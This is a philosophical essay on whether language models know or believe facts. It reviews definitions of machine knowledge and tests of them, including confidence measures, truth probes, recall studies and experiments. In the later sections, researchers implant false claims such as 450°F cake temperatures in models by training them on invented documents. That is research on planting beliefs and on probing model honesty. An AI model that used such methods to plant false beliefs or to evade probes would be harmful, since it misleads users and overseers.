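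McCarthy proposed two new ways to define mental words. A definition *relative to an approximate theory* defines a word within a theory that is only roughly true of the machine. For example, a theory about a thermostat's beliefs leaves out its springs and contacts. A *second-order structural definition* assigns beliefs to the machine's internal states, and we judge the assignment as a whole. In a good assignment, the machine's beliefs respond to its surroundings and, together with its goals, explain what it does. So we can't ask whether one state of the thermostat is the belief that the room is cold without also asking what the other states are and what the thermostat is for.

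The philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's remark about thermostats his favourite of the exaggerated claims people have made for computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). He recalls asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three. Searle thought that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats must be wrong, because a theory of belief has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

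That would refute an account of the everyday concept. McCarthy's concept is an explication, so it is allowed some odd verdicts, but it still does badly on similarity to the everyday one. We expect someone who believes that a room is cold to be able to do various things about it, like fetching a jumper or complaining, and to have some idea of what a room is. McCarthy also noted that the machines of his time, unlike us, rarely had beliefs about beliefs. He predicted that programs would need such beliefs to reason about what they don't know and where to find it. An agent that looks up Australia's capital because it isn't sure of the answer does something like this.

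### Paul's instrumental knowledge

L. A. Paul, who proposed "instrumental knowledge" with Yildirim in 2023, has since defined it more fully. Her *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (January 2026) starts from the idea that knowledge is information that something uses to guide action. This is much broader than the traditional analysis, which was made with people in mind. A worm that turns towards food could qualify as a knower, even though it can't give reasons for turning. The paper's taxonomy of knowers runs from worms to language models.

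Within this broad category, Paul separates two kinds of knowledge. *Worldly knowledge* is the ordinary human kind, which draws on a *world model*, an internal picture of what things there are and how they affect one another. *Instrumental knowledge* is what something has through the reliable and successful use of an instrument. In her example, a woman who presses the right button on a television remote whenever she wants the news clearly knows something, even if she has no idea what the remote sends to the television. But if the remote stopped working, she wouldn't know whether to change the batteries, move the vase blocking the signal or buy a new television, as someone with a good world model of televisions would.

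Instrumental belief is to ordinary belief roughly what instrumental knowledge is to worldly knowledge. It is a state that carries information and guides the use of the instrument, whether or not it belongs to a wider picture of the world. Paul then gives three conditions for knowing something instrumentally:

- it is true;
- the system has an instrumental belief in it;
- a reliable process produced that belief.

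These resemble the three traditional conditions, with a thinner kind of belief and an externalist version of justification. Paul offers them as necessary for instrumental knowledge but doesn't say that they are sufficient, so something could meet all three and still lack it.

The three conditions would allow us to say that the chatbot that answers "Canberra" instrumentally knows the capital of Australia, if it almost never gets a capital wrong. Its answer is true. There is a good case that it has an instrumental belief, because training left the network in a state that guides what the chatbot tells a tourist or puts in a crossword. The low error rate would make the process that produced this belief reliable.

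A chatbot that answers "Sydney" fails the truth condition, however confident it sounds and however it was trained. If it writes "Sydney" in every conversation and sends the tourist there, it still has an instrumental belief, but a false one. If it names Sydney in one conversation and Melbourne in the next, it probably has no instrumental belief about the capital. The conditions therefore let us distinguish being wrong from guessing, as we do with pupils.

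The case of the agent that read a hoax page supports the decision not to call the three conditions sufficient. The agent's belief is true, but whether the process behind it was reliable depends on how narrowly the process is described. Searching the web and reading the top result usually gives the right capital, but reading a page that assigns cities at random does not, and the agent did both. Philosophers who explain human knowledge by reliability face the same problem. On the broad description, the agent meets all three conditions, yet it still seems to have been right by luck.

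### Who is using the instrument?

In the example of the remote, the woman is clearly the user, and the knowledge is hers. With a chatbot, the most natural comparison puts the user in the woman's place and the chatbot in the remote's. On that comparison, the user knows things instrumentally, as Goddu, Noë and Thompson argued in their letter about maps and abacuses, and the definition gives the chatbot no more knowledge than it gives the remote.

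Yildirim and Paul's earlier paper instead treats text generation as the model's instrument. But it isn't clear that a bare model uses text generation for anything. The woman presses buttons because she wants the news, and she would walk over to the television or ask her son to do it if that were easier. A bare model has no such further aim, so next-word prediction seems to be something it does rather than an instrument it uses.

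A chatbot is a better fit. Its later training favoured helpful answers, so we can describe it as producing text in order to help, and it can try a different explanation if the user didn't follow the first. An agent fits better still. It can type a query into a search engine, read the results and try other words if the first ones brought up irrelevant results. It then uses the search engine just as the woman uses the remote, and it may understand as little about how the search engine works.

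A person can use an agent while the agent uses something else. A farmer uses his horse to get home while the horse uses landmarks to find the way, and each may know something the other doesn't. So Paul can answer the objection from tools when it is applied to agents, and perhaps to chatbots. To answer it for bare models, she needs an account of "use" that applies to them but not to stomachs, and it is hard to see what that would be.

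### Why not thermostats?

Under Paul's definition, language models can know things and thermostats can't. Language models qualify because they reliably succeed on a wide range of questions, and because her conditions don't require a world model or an ordinary ability with language, both of which she thinks they lack. It is harder to see what excludes thermostats.

Suppose a thermostat with a reliable sensor registers 15 degrees in a room that is at 15 degrees. Its reading is true, and its state carries that information and causes it to turn on the boiler. This is very close to Paul's starting idea of information used to guide action. Unless "instrumental belief" requires more than this, the thermostat meets every condition.

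Excluding it is still consistent with the conditions, because they are only necessary, but the exclusion doesn't follow from them and must rest on some further requirement. Admitting models raises the same problem. Anything that fails one of the three conditions lacks instrumental knowledge, but meeting all three isn't enough to show that something has it, so the case for including the chatbot must also rest on something outside the list. This is the definition's main weakness by Carnap's standard of exactness.

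Yildirim and Paul's paper defines instrumental knowledge by a set of abilities, which could distinguish a chatbot from a thermostat. A thermostat can do only one thing with the information that the room is at 15 degrees. A chatbot can use the information that Canberra is the capital to plan a trip, correct a pupil's essay or explain why an embassy is not in Sydney, and nobody prepared it for each of these tasks separately. This criterion is better than requiring that a knower *use* an instrument rather than be one, which would be awkward to rely on here because people already object that models are only instruments.

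Range comes in degrees, so this requirement draws no sharp line. A modern thermostat might also report the temperature to a phone, close the blinds and estimate next month's bill. Perhaps it is a borderline case, as worms may be at the other end of the taxonomy. That seems acceptable, since a useful definition can have borderline cases. But if range is what matters, the definition should include it as a condition and give some indication of how much a knower needs.

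### Do models lack a picture of the world?

Paul's classification of language models also assumes that they have neither world models nor ordinary language ability. If that assumption is false, the chatbot still meets her conditions for instrumental knowledge, just as an electrician who understands televisions can still work the remote. But a model with a good enough picture of the world could have worldly knowledge as well, and calling its knowledge "instrumental" would understate what it knows.

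The part about language looks hard to defend. By 2025 language models were reliably passing short, controlled versions of Turing's test. In their review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues report that language models appear to have some understanding of language, and image recognition systems some understanding of objects and scenes. Since they say only "some", Paul could still reply that this isn't the *ordinary* ability, which people acquire by talking with one another about things they can both see. But that would be a claim about how models acquired their ability, and they could have a great deal of it even if the claim were true.

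It is harder to tell whether language models have world models. The Othello experiment found one for a tiny artificial world, but in 2023 GPT-4 struggled with a problem about balancing a ball on a box when the wording changed. Models have since proved new theorems, which is hard to explain as a feel for which phrases go together, although mathematical structures differ from physical situations. However, Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers are better at finding single concepts inside a network than at finding how these combine into a claim. They may find representations of Australia and of heat and still be far from reading off the claim that Australia is hot.

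The unqualified claim that language models lack world models is therefore now too strong, at least for some subjects. Yildirim and Paul's earlier view fits the evidence better. They thought that a model could recover worldly knowledge to varying degrees, depending on a trade-off between the resources needed to build a world model and the demands of its tasks. For example, a system that has to direct a delivery van around Canberra probably needs a map of the city, while one that only has to continue a tourist brochure can do without it.

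This trade-off is also where the proposal is most fruitful in Carnap's sense, because here it makes predictions. If a chatbot knows about balancing only instrumentally, it should do well on familiar wordings and badly when someone swaps "ball" for "sphere". Training it on tasks that can't be done by wording alone should close the gap. Researchers could test both predictions without asking whether instrumental knowledge is really knowledge.

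### Taking the human features out

Paul introduces a new kind of knowledge alongside the human kind. One could instead take an existing theory made for people and remove whatever applies only to them. Cappelen and Dever do this for theories of meaning in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They ask whether humans and AI systems can share concepts, and think philosophers' theories of meaning are too centred on humans to allow a fair answer.

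Cappelen and Dever start from *externalism*, the view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history. In Saul Kripke's version, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers, each intending to use the name as the previous one did, leads back to the people who named him. A chatbot may not have intentions. But perhaps intentions matter in this theory only because they keep the chain connected, and something else could do that in a chatbot, such as the way training ties its use of "Aristotle" to the uses in its training text. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of step *anthropocentric abstraction*, because it replaces a human feature in the theory with a more general one, of which the human feature is one example.

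*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects one replacement of this kind, arguing that a model can't borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers because deference can't replace the intentions the model lacks. The disagreement is about whether intention is essential to meaning or just a feature of the human case. The method of abstraction can't settle this by itself, because anyone who removes the intentions has already assumed that they are inessential.

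Cappelen and Dever recognize that we can abstract too much or too little. If we abstract too little, a machine is ruled out because it lacks some detail of human life, such as having attended a naming ceremony. If we abstract too much, a footprint means "a man walked here" in the same way as the sentence does. One guide they discuss is to prefer the interpretation that would give the interpreter the most knowledge. For example, we have a reason to treat a chatbot's "Canberra" as a name for the city if doing so lets us learn about the city from what the chatbot writes. The guide is sensible, but it may not prevent too much abstraction, since we can also learn a lot from footprints. A review in the *Philosophical Quarterly* describes the contribution of their book, *Making AI Intelligible*, as high-level observations about how a theory of AI meaning should proceed. That description seems fair,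 and much of the detail remains to be filled in.

The same method would work on "know". We could start with the traditional analysis, keep truth and some dependable connection with the facts, and ask whether each remaining feature is necessary for knowledge or is included only because people happen to have it. Sense organs seem to be included only because people have them, since an agent can learn about Canberra from a website. The ability to give reasons is harder to classify, because Sellars thought it essential and Kornblith, who credits plovers with knowledge, does not. The method gives us a useful list of features to keep or remove, but it doesn't settle the old disagreements about them.

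### Goals and models without a mind

Chalmers avoids much of this by leaving the everyday concepts unchanged and defining broader ones alongside them. He wants to explain what AI systems do. Philosophers call belief, desire and the like *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Chalmers argues that we can't understand an AI system without something like these attitudes. If we learn only that the concepts of war and tomorrow are active inside it, we can't tell whether it expects a war tomorrow, is aiming for one or is supposing one for the sake of argument.

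We usually take "belief" and "desire" to require a mind, however, and engineers are more comfortable talking about a system's goals and its model of its surroundings. So Chalmers proposes *generalised propositional attitudes*, which require neither a mind nor the structure of a sentence. Examples include the map-like representation of places in a mouse's brain and the states of McCarthy's thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees Fahrenheit and aims for 70. Chalmers doubts that the thermostat has attitudes in the ordinary sense. He expects researchers to keep refining these categories as they learn more, and calls this a project of conceptual engineering.

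The broader concepts help with the odd question of whether a chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia when nobody is using it. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are currently active from those that can be activated, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the active attitudes would be in its temporary activity and the others in its *weights*, the numbers set by training. The belief about Canberra can therefore exist between conversations, as the sleeper's belief about Paris does.

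The other problem is that chatbots change their answers. Chalmers replies that people give wrong answers too, and that we should look at the pattern. If a system consistently gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief. If the answer depends on how someone phrases the question, he compares it with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*, as when a man says that he isn't superstitious but won't book a room on the thirteenth floor. A chatbot that says "Canberra" when asked and "Sydney" when pressed might be in this condition. Chalmers is discussing belief here. Adding conditions for truth and reliability would give a concept of generalised knowledge, which would certainly apply to the thermostat.

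His second, simpler device is the *quasi-belief*, a term he defines himself. A system has quasi-beliefs as long as we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, and he readily admits that they are "cheap". A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner has them if it carries a map of the flat, because we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute to be of much use. Even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet talking to a current chatbot seems different in kind. Congdon is right that the concept doesn't explain this difference, but it doesn't hide it either. "Animal" covers both sponges and chimpanzees, and people still study what chimpanzees can do that sponges can't. We can likewise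 compare how many quasi-beliefs each system has and how well they fit together, and we will find that ELIZA has hardly any.

Congdon's other objection is more serious. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", which suggests that they describe the model's situation and reveal little about the model itself. Congdon prefers to say that models predict and steer, rather than believe and desire. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the internal record of what is true changed little when models were told to play a historical character, which partly answers the objection. But quasi-beliefs are defined by behaviour, not by what is inside the model, so an interpreter who ignores the instruction to play a part will still credit the model with the villain's opinions. Generalised attitudes are the better tool for deciding which of a chatbot's statements to rely on,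 because researchers can look for them in the network as well as in what it writes.

### Does a model that meets the definition know?

Suppose researchers agree on one of these definitions, and a chatbot meets it for the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Whether the chatbot therefore *knows* this depends on what kind of definition they chose.

Showing that a model satisfies a stipulated concept doesn't show that it satisfies the ordinary one. "Quasi-belief" is the clearest case, because Chalmers defined it so that having quasi-beliefs implies nothing about having beliefs. He wouldn't regard this as a loss, since he takes disputes over what is *really* belief to be at least partly verbal. Still, it is a mistake to switch from quasi-belief to belief partway through an argument, just as it is a mistake to conclude that two handrails feel equally cold because they have the same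 temperature.

Cappelen and Dever say that theories of meaning are too human-centred. If their method succeeds, removing the human features corrects a mistaken account of a concept we already had, and a machine that satisfies the corrected account means things in the same sense as we do. A theory of knowledge could be revised in the same way. If the revised theory were correct, a machine that satisfied it would know things in the same sense as we do. Strawson's objection wouldn't apply, because the revision wouldn't have changed the subject.

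There is also a case between these, in which we extend the concept of knowledge as mathematicians extended the concept of number. They once used "number" only for what we count with, and later included negative numbers. Minus three is now a number in the full sense, but some of what we could say about the old numbers doesn't apply to it. For example, a field can't have minus three sheep in it. Similarly, "it knows" might be true of the chatbot, but we would have to learn which of the usual conclusions we could still draw.

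Paul calls instrumental knowledge a kind of knowledge. That needs support, since a toy gun, for example, isn't a kind of gun. She begins with the idea that knowledge in general is information that something uses to guide action. If so, instrumental knowledge and worldly knowledge are both varieties of knowledge, and a chatbot with either one literally knows something. But a thermostat also uses information to guide action, so Paul has to narrow the definition to exclude it. Whether chatbots still count depends on how she narrows it. If she requires a wide range of uses, they do. A critic who instead requires a life of one's own, or an ability to answer for what one says, will exclude most chatbots along with the thermostat.

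Even a definition that everyone accepted would leave some questions open. If the house seller's AI agent used the surveyor's accurate report to draft a repair budget, the agent probably meets all three of Paul's conditions. The seller's lawyer could grant this and still reply that her client promised to disclose what was *known*, and that nobody wrote the contract with Paul's definition in mind.

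## Whether tests of what a model knows agree with one another

Carnap's replacement of "warmer" with "temperature" worked partly because different thermometers agree. Mercury and electronic thermometers rely on quite different effects but give nearly the same reading in the same bath, which is good evidence that they measure the same thing. By contrast, a French mineralogist showed in 1863 that the word "jade" covered two minerals with different compositions, which look so alike that carvers had given them the same name.

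A concept of machine knowledge, whether Paul's or anyone else's, picks out a single thing if the different signs of knowledge usually occur together. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra", keep that answer under pressure, reason correctly from it, and have something in its network that marks it as true. If passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others, "know" is like "jade", which covers two different minerals, and researchers would be better off with several words.

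### Are platypuses mammals?

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. On these definitions, a model knows a fact if the fact is:

- *consistently believed*: it is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it;
- *justified*: it is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a justification, such as reasons the model can give;
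- *in the knowledge bank*: it belongs to a store of things the model knows, which the definition does not break down further;
- *virtuously believed*: it is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth;
- *useful for prediction*: it is true, the model believes it, and believing it mostly leads to other relevant beliefs that are true.

Fierro and colleagues tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the consistency definition. It passes the justification definition, because the step-by-step explanation they requested included warm blood, fur and milk, and the fact that platypuses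 belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs. It also passes the prediction definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true in most cases.

The disagreement is less serious than it looks. People mean "mammals don't lay eggs", like "birds fly", as a generalisation with exceptions, and the model stated the exception when it had room to. The consistency definition is also too strict for people, since it requires anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, which nobody does. The justification test is rather lenient. Fierro and colleagues judged the model's reasons to be correct, but they didn't check whether the model had relied on them to reach its answer.

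The paper attributes two of the definitions to the wrong philosopher. It credits the justified-true-belief analysis to Robert Nozick and describes Gettier's 1963 article as a challenge to that analysis. But Nozick published his theory in 1981, and it doesn't require justification. In his view, a true belief is knowledge if it tracks the truth, which roughly means that the person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false, and would still hold it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. This is another test of knowledge, and Llama may well pass it, regardless of what it can explain. If platypuses weren't mammals, zoologists would presumably have said so, the training text would have been different, and Llama would have given a different answer.

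The paper attributes the knowledge-bank definition to Timothy Williamson and calls his view "relativist", with truth depending on the agent. On one reading the paper considers, a model knows whatever it asserts. Williamson thinks that knowledge is too basic to break down into parts, but he also thinks that nobody can know a falsehood, so a chatbot that says Sydney is the capital of Australia wouldn't know that it is. In a 2024 survey by Fierro and colleagues, 84% of the philosophers disagreed with the knowledge-bank definition, but this doesn't show that they disagreed with Williamson.

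The respondents also disagreed about whether knowledge should have a different definition for non-humans. Among philosophers, 33% said it should and 30% said it shouldn't, while computer scientists favoured a different definition by 44% to 34%. The groups were further apart on whether models know things now, which philosophers were much more likely to deny, perhaps partly because the groups have different tests in mind. Among computer scientists, 52% agreed that knowledge is just true belief, while 49% of philosophers disagreed, although the survey didn't mention the demand for consistency. The virtue definition had the most support overall, from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. It is also one of the hardest to apply, because there is no agreed way to find out whether a model believes something only because it aims at the truth.

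### How sure is the model?

Most of these definitions require the model to be confident. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common ways of measuring confidence. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. She can ask for the capital a hundred times and count how often it says "Canberra". Or she can write "Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false?" and look up the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word.

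Tests of what a model knows can give different results for reasons that have little to do with the model. Suppose the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 51% and "Sydney" 49%, and the chatbot is asked the question 100 times. If the software always picks the most probable word, the chatbot will say "Canberra" all 100 times and look certain. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the chatbot will say "Canberra" about 51 times. The count therefore depends partly on which setting the user chooses.

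As a remedy, Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full range of probabilities with the same settings as in training. But they still see no explanation of why the spread of answers should reveal how confident a model is. They also question the probabilities themselves, because the network assigns them to pieces of text rather than to claims. For example, it gives "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" separate probabilities, though both make the same claim. They conclude that models may have degrees of confidence that current methods fail to measure.

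This means that when two tests disagree about what a model believes, one of the tests may be faulty, though it doesn't show that the methods do fail. If a test is faulty, the disagreement gives us no reason to think that there are two kinds of belief.

### Looking for truth inside the network

One way around the problem is to look inside the network with a probe, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with models playing historical figures. Early truth probes seemed to work well. Researchers gave a model thousands of simple statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and trained the probe to tell the true ones from the false ones using only the model's internal activity.

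In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one of these probes for an early Llama model and tested it on negated sentences. On scientific facts like "The earth orbits the sun", which it hadn't seen in training, the probe was right 83% of the time. On sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 41% of the time, worse than chance. They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on which layer of the network the probe read.

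A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would have been correct about 17% of the time, because it would have classified each negated sentence the same way as the original. The actual probe did better, but it had clearly learned to detect something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences rather than truth itself. Its failure doesn't show that the model lacked a view about the earth and the sun, since the model may have contained something better that the probe didn't find.

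The same two philosophers then tried to say what a better probe should look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like:

- *accuracy*: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs;
- *coherence*: it gives matching verdicts on sentences that mean the same, opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, and sensible ones on combinations of sentences;
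- *uniformity*: it works in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on plants;
- *use*: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Each condition comes in degrees, and none is enough by itself. An accurate probe might be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to check online, because these match the truth on any list of uncontroversial facts. A coherent probe might be detecting what is true in some consistent story. For example, the statements that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories mostly fit together, but a model can keep track of them without believing that Holmes existed.

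The condition of use addresses a different weakness. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers may be able to read information from a network even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the network's activity and see how its behavior changes. For instance, when researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, models got worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a similar experiment on belief, in which a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its internal record of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the record.

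The evidence on uniformity is less encouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study in which the pattern that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negative. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions behind existing probes and proposes a new one that sorts statements into more than two classes.

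Models might keep track of truth with different mechanisms for different subjects, such as one for cities and another for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single belief-like representation. This alone wouldn't mean that we need more than one concept of knowledge. We use the word "recognise" for both faces and printed words without difficulty, even though people use partly different areas of the brain to recognise them.

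### Answers that never come out

People can often recognise a name they couldn't have produced. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in three small models from Meta, Mistral and Google. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A model's score on a question is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer ranks higher, and a score of 1 counts as full knowledge.

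A model's score depends on how the tester ranks the answers. One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. Ranking the answers by how likely Google's Gemma model was to write them put "BMW" first, and placed the right answer above the wrong one in only three of the eight pairs. Ranking them by how likely Gemma was to call each answer true got five pairs right, and a probe trained on Gemma's internal activity got all eight.

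Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using 1,000 answers from the model to each question. The probe did better than the best outside measure for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

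They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and we do say that someone in this state knows the word. But she normally recognises it as soon as somebody says it, whereas Gemma, when asked to judge "Volvo Buses", rated it exactly as likely to be true as "BMW Group". It's also hard to see how an answer that a model never gives could meet the condition of use. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it can't simply have memorised the answers, and the information must have come from the model. But the model itself may not be able to do much with that information.

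A larger study suggests that much of the gap may be a problem of recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, looking only at what the models wrote. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can usually supply it when shown the article up to the point where the fact appears. They count it as *known* only if the model can usually answer four questions about it without that help. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions ask for the club and two ask for the band, in different wordings. "Usually" means in more than half of the gradable answers, out of eight attempts.

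GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the leading models at the time, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The leading models had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but they were much worse at recalling the rare ones. When a question reversed the direction in which the article stated a fact, models were worse at answering it but no worse at picking the answer from a list.

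A model can pass one reasonable test and fail another on hundreds of the same facts, but these disagreements nearly all go the same way. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model knew a fact without reasoning but failed the test for having encoded it. This is partly to be expected, because one of the encoding tasks is one of the four questions with the article's text added as a hint. But hints can also mislead, and here they hardly ever did. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might also bring out some knowledge that seems accessible only from inside a network. If so, better prompts should make tests of a model's internals and tests of its answers agree more often.

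### Cakes at 450 degrees

A model that has learned a fact normally tends to pass many tests of whether it knows that fact, so it is hard to tell whether the tests measure the same thing. Researchers can tell the tests apart by giving a model false beliefs. Nobody can know a falsehood, but most definitions of knowledge require belief, so tests of belief are also relevant to knowledge.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in a large Llama model. Some were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The researchers told the model the claim in its prompt, edited the network directly, or trained it further on 40,000 invented documents, such as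 articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted.

They then measured how deep the belief went in three ways. They tested its *generality* by giving the model tasks where a hotter oven would make a difference, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested its *robustness* by telling the model that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find the mistakes in a text that repeated the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four rounds. Finally, they used probes to see whether the model's *internal representation* of the claim resembled those of true statements.

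The tests gave conflicting results for the prompted models. These models used the false claim in their tasks, and a standard truth probe mostly classed it as true, but they often abandoned it under pressure. Training on invented documents worked much better. Most of the resulting beliefs passed most of the tests, but the absurd ones did not. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

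Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, using probes trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes distinguished most of the falsehoods, including most of those from invented documents. They failed with the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers warn that if a probe can distinguish a claim from truths, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. Their invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that.

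In these experiments, the tests mostly agree when a claim fits with what the model has already learned, and disagree when it doesn't. Similarly, a student who has memorised a wrong formula may use it throughout an exam but still see that it can't be right when a teacher asks what it implies.

A follow-up shows why agreement between tests can also mislead. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a single model that would believe any false claim in a marked part of its prompt. They trained a small model on invented documents about thousands of such claims, then tested it on new ones. They counted it as believing a claim if it acted on the claim without mentioning that the prompt was the source. On simple questions, it did this 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on ten thousand claims. They also found little sign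 of words like "false" or "wrong" when they used a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into words. But when challenged, the model still gave up the claims more often than models each trained on a single claim.

They then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt, which is almost exactly what their measure of belief counts. The model's scores improved on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that training against a measure makes it harder to trust. The same problem arises with commercial chatbots, because companies train them to be consistent, explain their answers and stand by correct ones. A chatbot could therefore pass several tests because its developers had trained it for each one separately. That explanation becomes less plausible as the tests become more varied, because at some point the easiest way to pass them all is to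 have learned the fact.

### How much disagreement is too much?

Disagreement between tests doesn't by itself rule out a single concept, because people's answers disagree too. Radford's quiz contestant gets the date of the queen's death right but has no confidence in it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a plan that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives over a gamble. Only 22% of another group chose the same plan when told that 400 people would die. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect models to be perfectly coherent, since people aren't either but are coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful.

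Some apparent contradictions are also reasonable. Levinstein and Herrmann mention that economists have responded to the experiment about the 600 lives by arguing that the wording of a question can carry information. A chatbot that becomes less sure about Canberra when a user objects may be treating the objection as weak evidence. That would make some hesitation reasonable, but hardly a switch to "Sydney".

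Research on memory suggests what kind of evidence would count against treating knowledge as a single concept. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. But he got better from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember having done it before. Some people with Parkinson's disease have the opposite problem. They remember the practice sessions but don't pick up certain habits that other people acquire from them. If only Molaison's pattern existed, remembering events might just be a harder use of the same ability as learning skills. Because each ability can fail while the other survives, psychologists concluded that "memory" covers more than one thing.

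For language models, the equivalent would be many ordinary facts that pass one test and fail another, together with many that do the reverse. Suppose a model can give good reasons for 50 facts out of 100, and sticks to 50 of the 100 under pressure. If the two abilities are unrelated, about 25 facts will pass both tests. If they depend on the same thing, nearly all 50 will. There is no exact cutoff between one concept and two, but using one word for both abilities would be misleading at 25 and would do little harm at 45. Two tests can also differ in difficulty and still measure the same ability, as when 90 facts pass the easy test, 60 pass the hard one, and all 60 are among the 90.

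Researchers would first have to rule out faults in the tests, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Millière and Buckner point out that it can also succeed by exploiting superficial patterns. The probes that failed on negated sentences are a warning about such faults, because we learned more about the probes than about the model from their failure.

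By this standard, the evidence so far favours a single scale for ordinary facts. Calderon and colleagues found that models almost never passed the harder test while failing the easier one. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap that also ran in one direction on average. The best evidence for failures in both directions comes from implanted falsehoods. Prompted claims passed the standard truth probe but did not hold up under pressure, whereas many claims from invented documents held up under pressure but failed the stricter probes. But these results came from different probes on models of different sizes, and the stricter probes may have been detecting the style of the documents. The most direct way to check for a single scale would be to run all of the tests on the same ordinary facts in the same model, which none of these studies did.

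If a chatbot answers "Canberra" however it is asked for Australia's capital, names Australia when asked which country has Canberra as its capital, and sticks to both answers, saying that it "knows" the capital leaves out very little. The word is much less informative when a model has encoded a fact but can't recall it without help, so anyone asking whether the model knows such a fact needs to specify which test they mean. When a pupil can pick a capital from a list but can't name it, teachers already say that the pupil recognises the answer but can't recall it, and researchers can say the same of a model.

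## What people use the word "know" for, and which uses carry over to models

Which test matters depends on why someone is asking. Teachers say that pupils know things, even though they could ask narrower questions about them instead. Some people think it is pointless to ask what a model knows because narrower questions would tell us everything we need, but the same argument would apply to pupils. If we work out why teachers use the word "know", we can ask whether it could serve the same purpose when we talk about models.

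### Someone to ask about the tiger

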